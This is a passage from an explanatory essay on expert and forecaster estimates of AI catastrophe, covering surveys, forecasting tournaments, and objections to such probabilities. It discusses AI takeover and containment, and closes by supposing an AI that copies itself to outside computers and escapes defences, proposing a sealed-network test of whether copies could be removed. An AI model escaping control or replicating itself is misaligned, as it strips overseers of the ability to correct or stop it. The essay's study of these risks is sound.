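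AI experts are not always familiar with the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. This could mean that learning the argument persuades people, or that people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

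Individual estimates are easy to misread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Christiano alongside other people's estimates of extinction and similar outcomes, but Christiano gave that number in 2023 for the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounted for 22 of the 46 percentage points.

The 2022 forecasts in the table come from a tournament with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Their record therefore gives little reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%.

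Forecasters may also underestimate AI's progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. The hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano cited a year later suggest that this forecast may have been too low. Most of the panel's forecasts also implied much slower progress than AI company leaders were predicting. If the panel did underestimate progress, short timelines are more credible, but faster progress would also give defenders better AI, so the danger may not rise as much.

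Narayanan and Kapoor object to all such probabilities. Car insurers can count past crashes, and poker players can calculate the odds, but nobody has a record of AI takeovers or a reliable model of one. This is a good reason not to base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

These estimates also reveal very little about containment. A forecaster could arrive at a 5% chance of catastrophe from a 50% chance that someone builds a dangerously misaligned AI and a 10% chance that it then escapes every defence, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences usually work. Another could arrive at the same figure from a 5% chance that someone builds one and no chance of containing it, which would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that defences don't work.

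A more useful survey would suppose that an AI had copied itself to outside computers and ask how likely it is that at least one copy would still be running a month later. Researchers could test parts of the answer on a sealed network, with one team trying to find and remove the copies.
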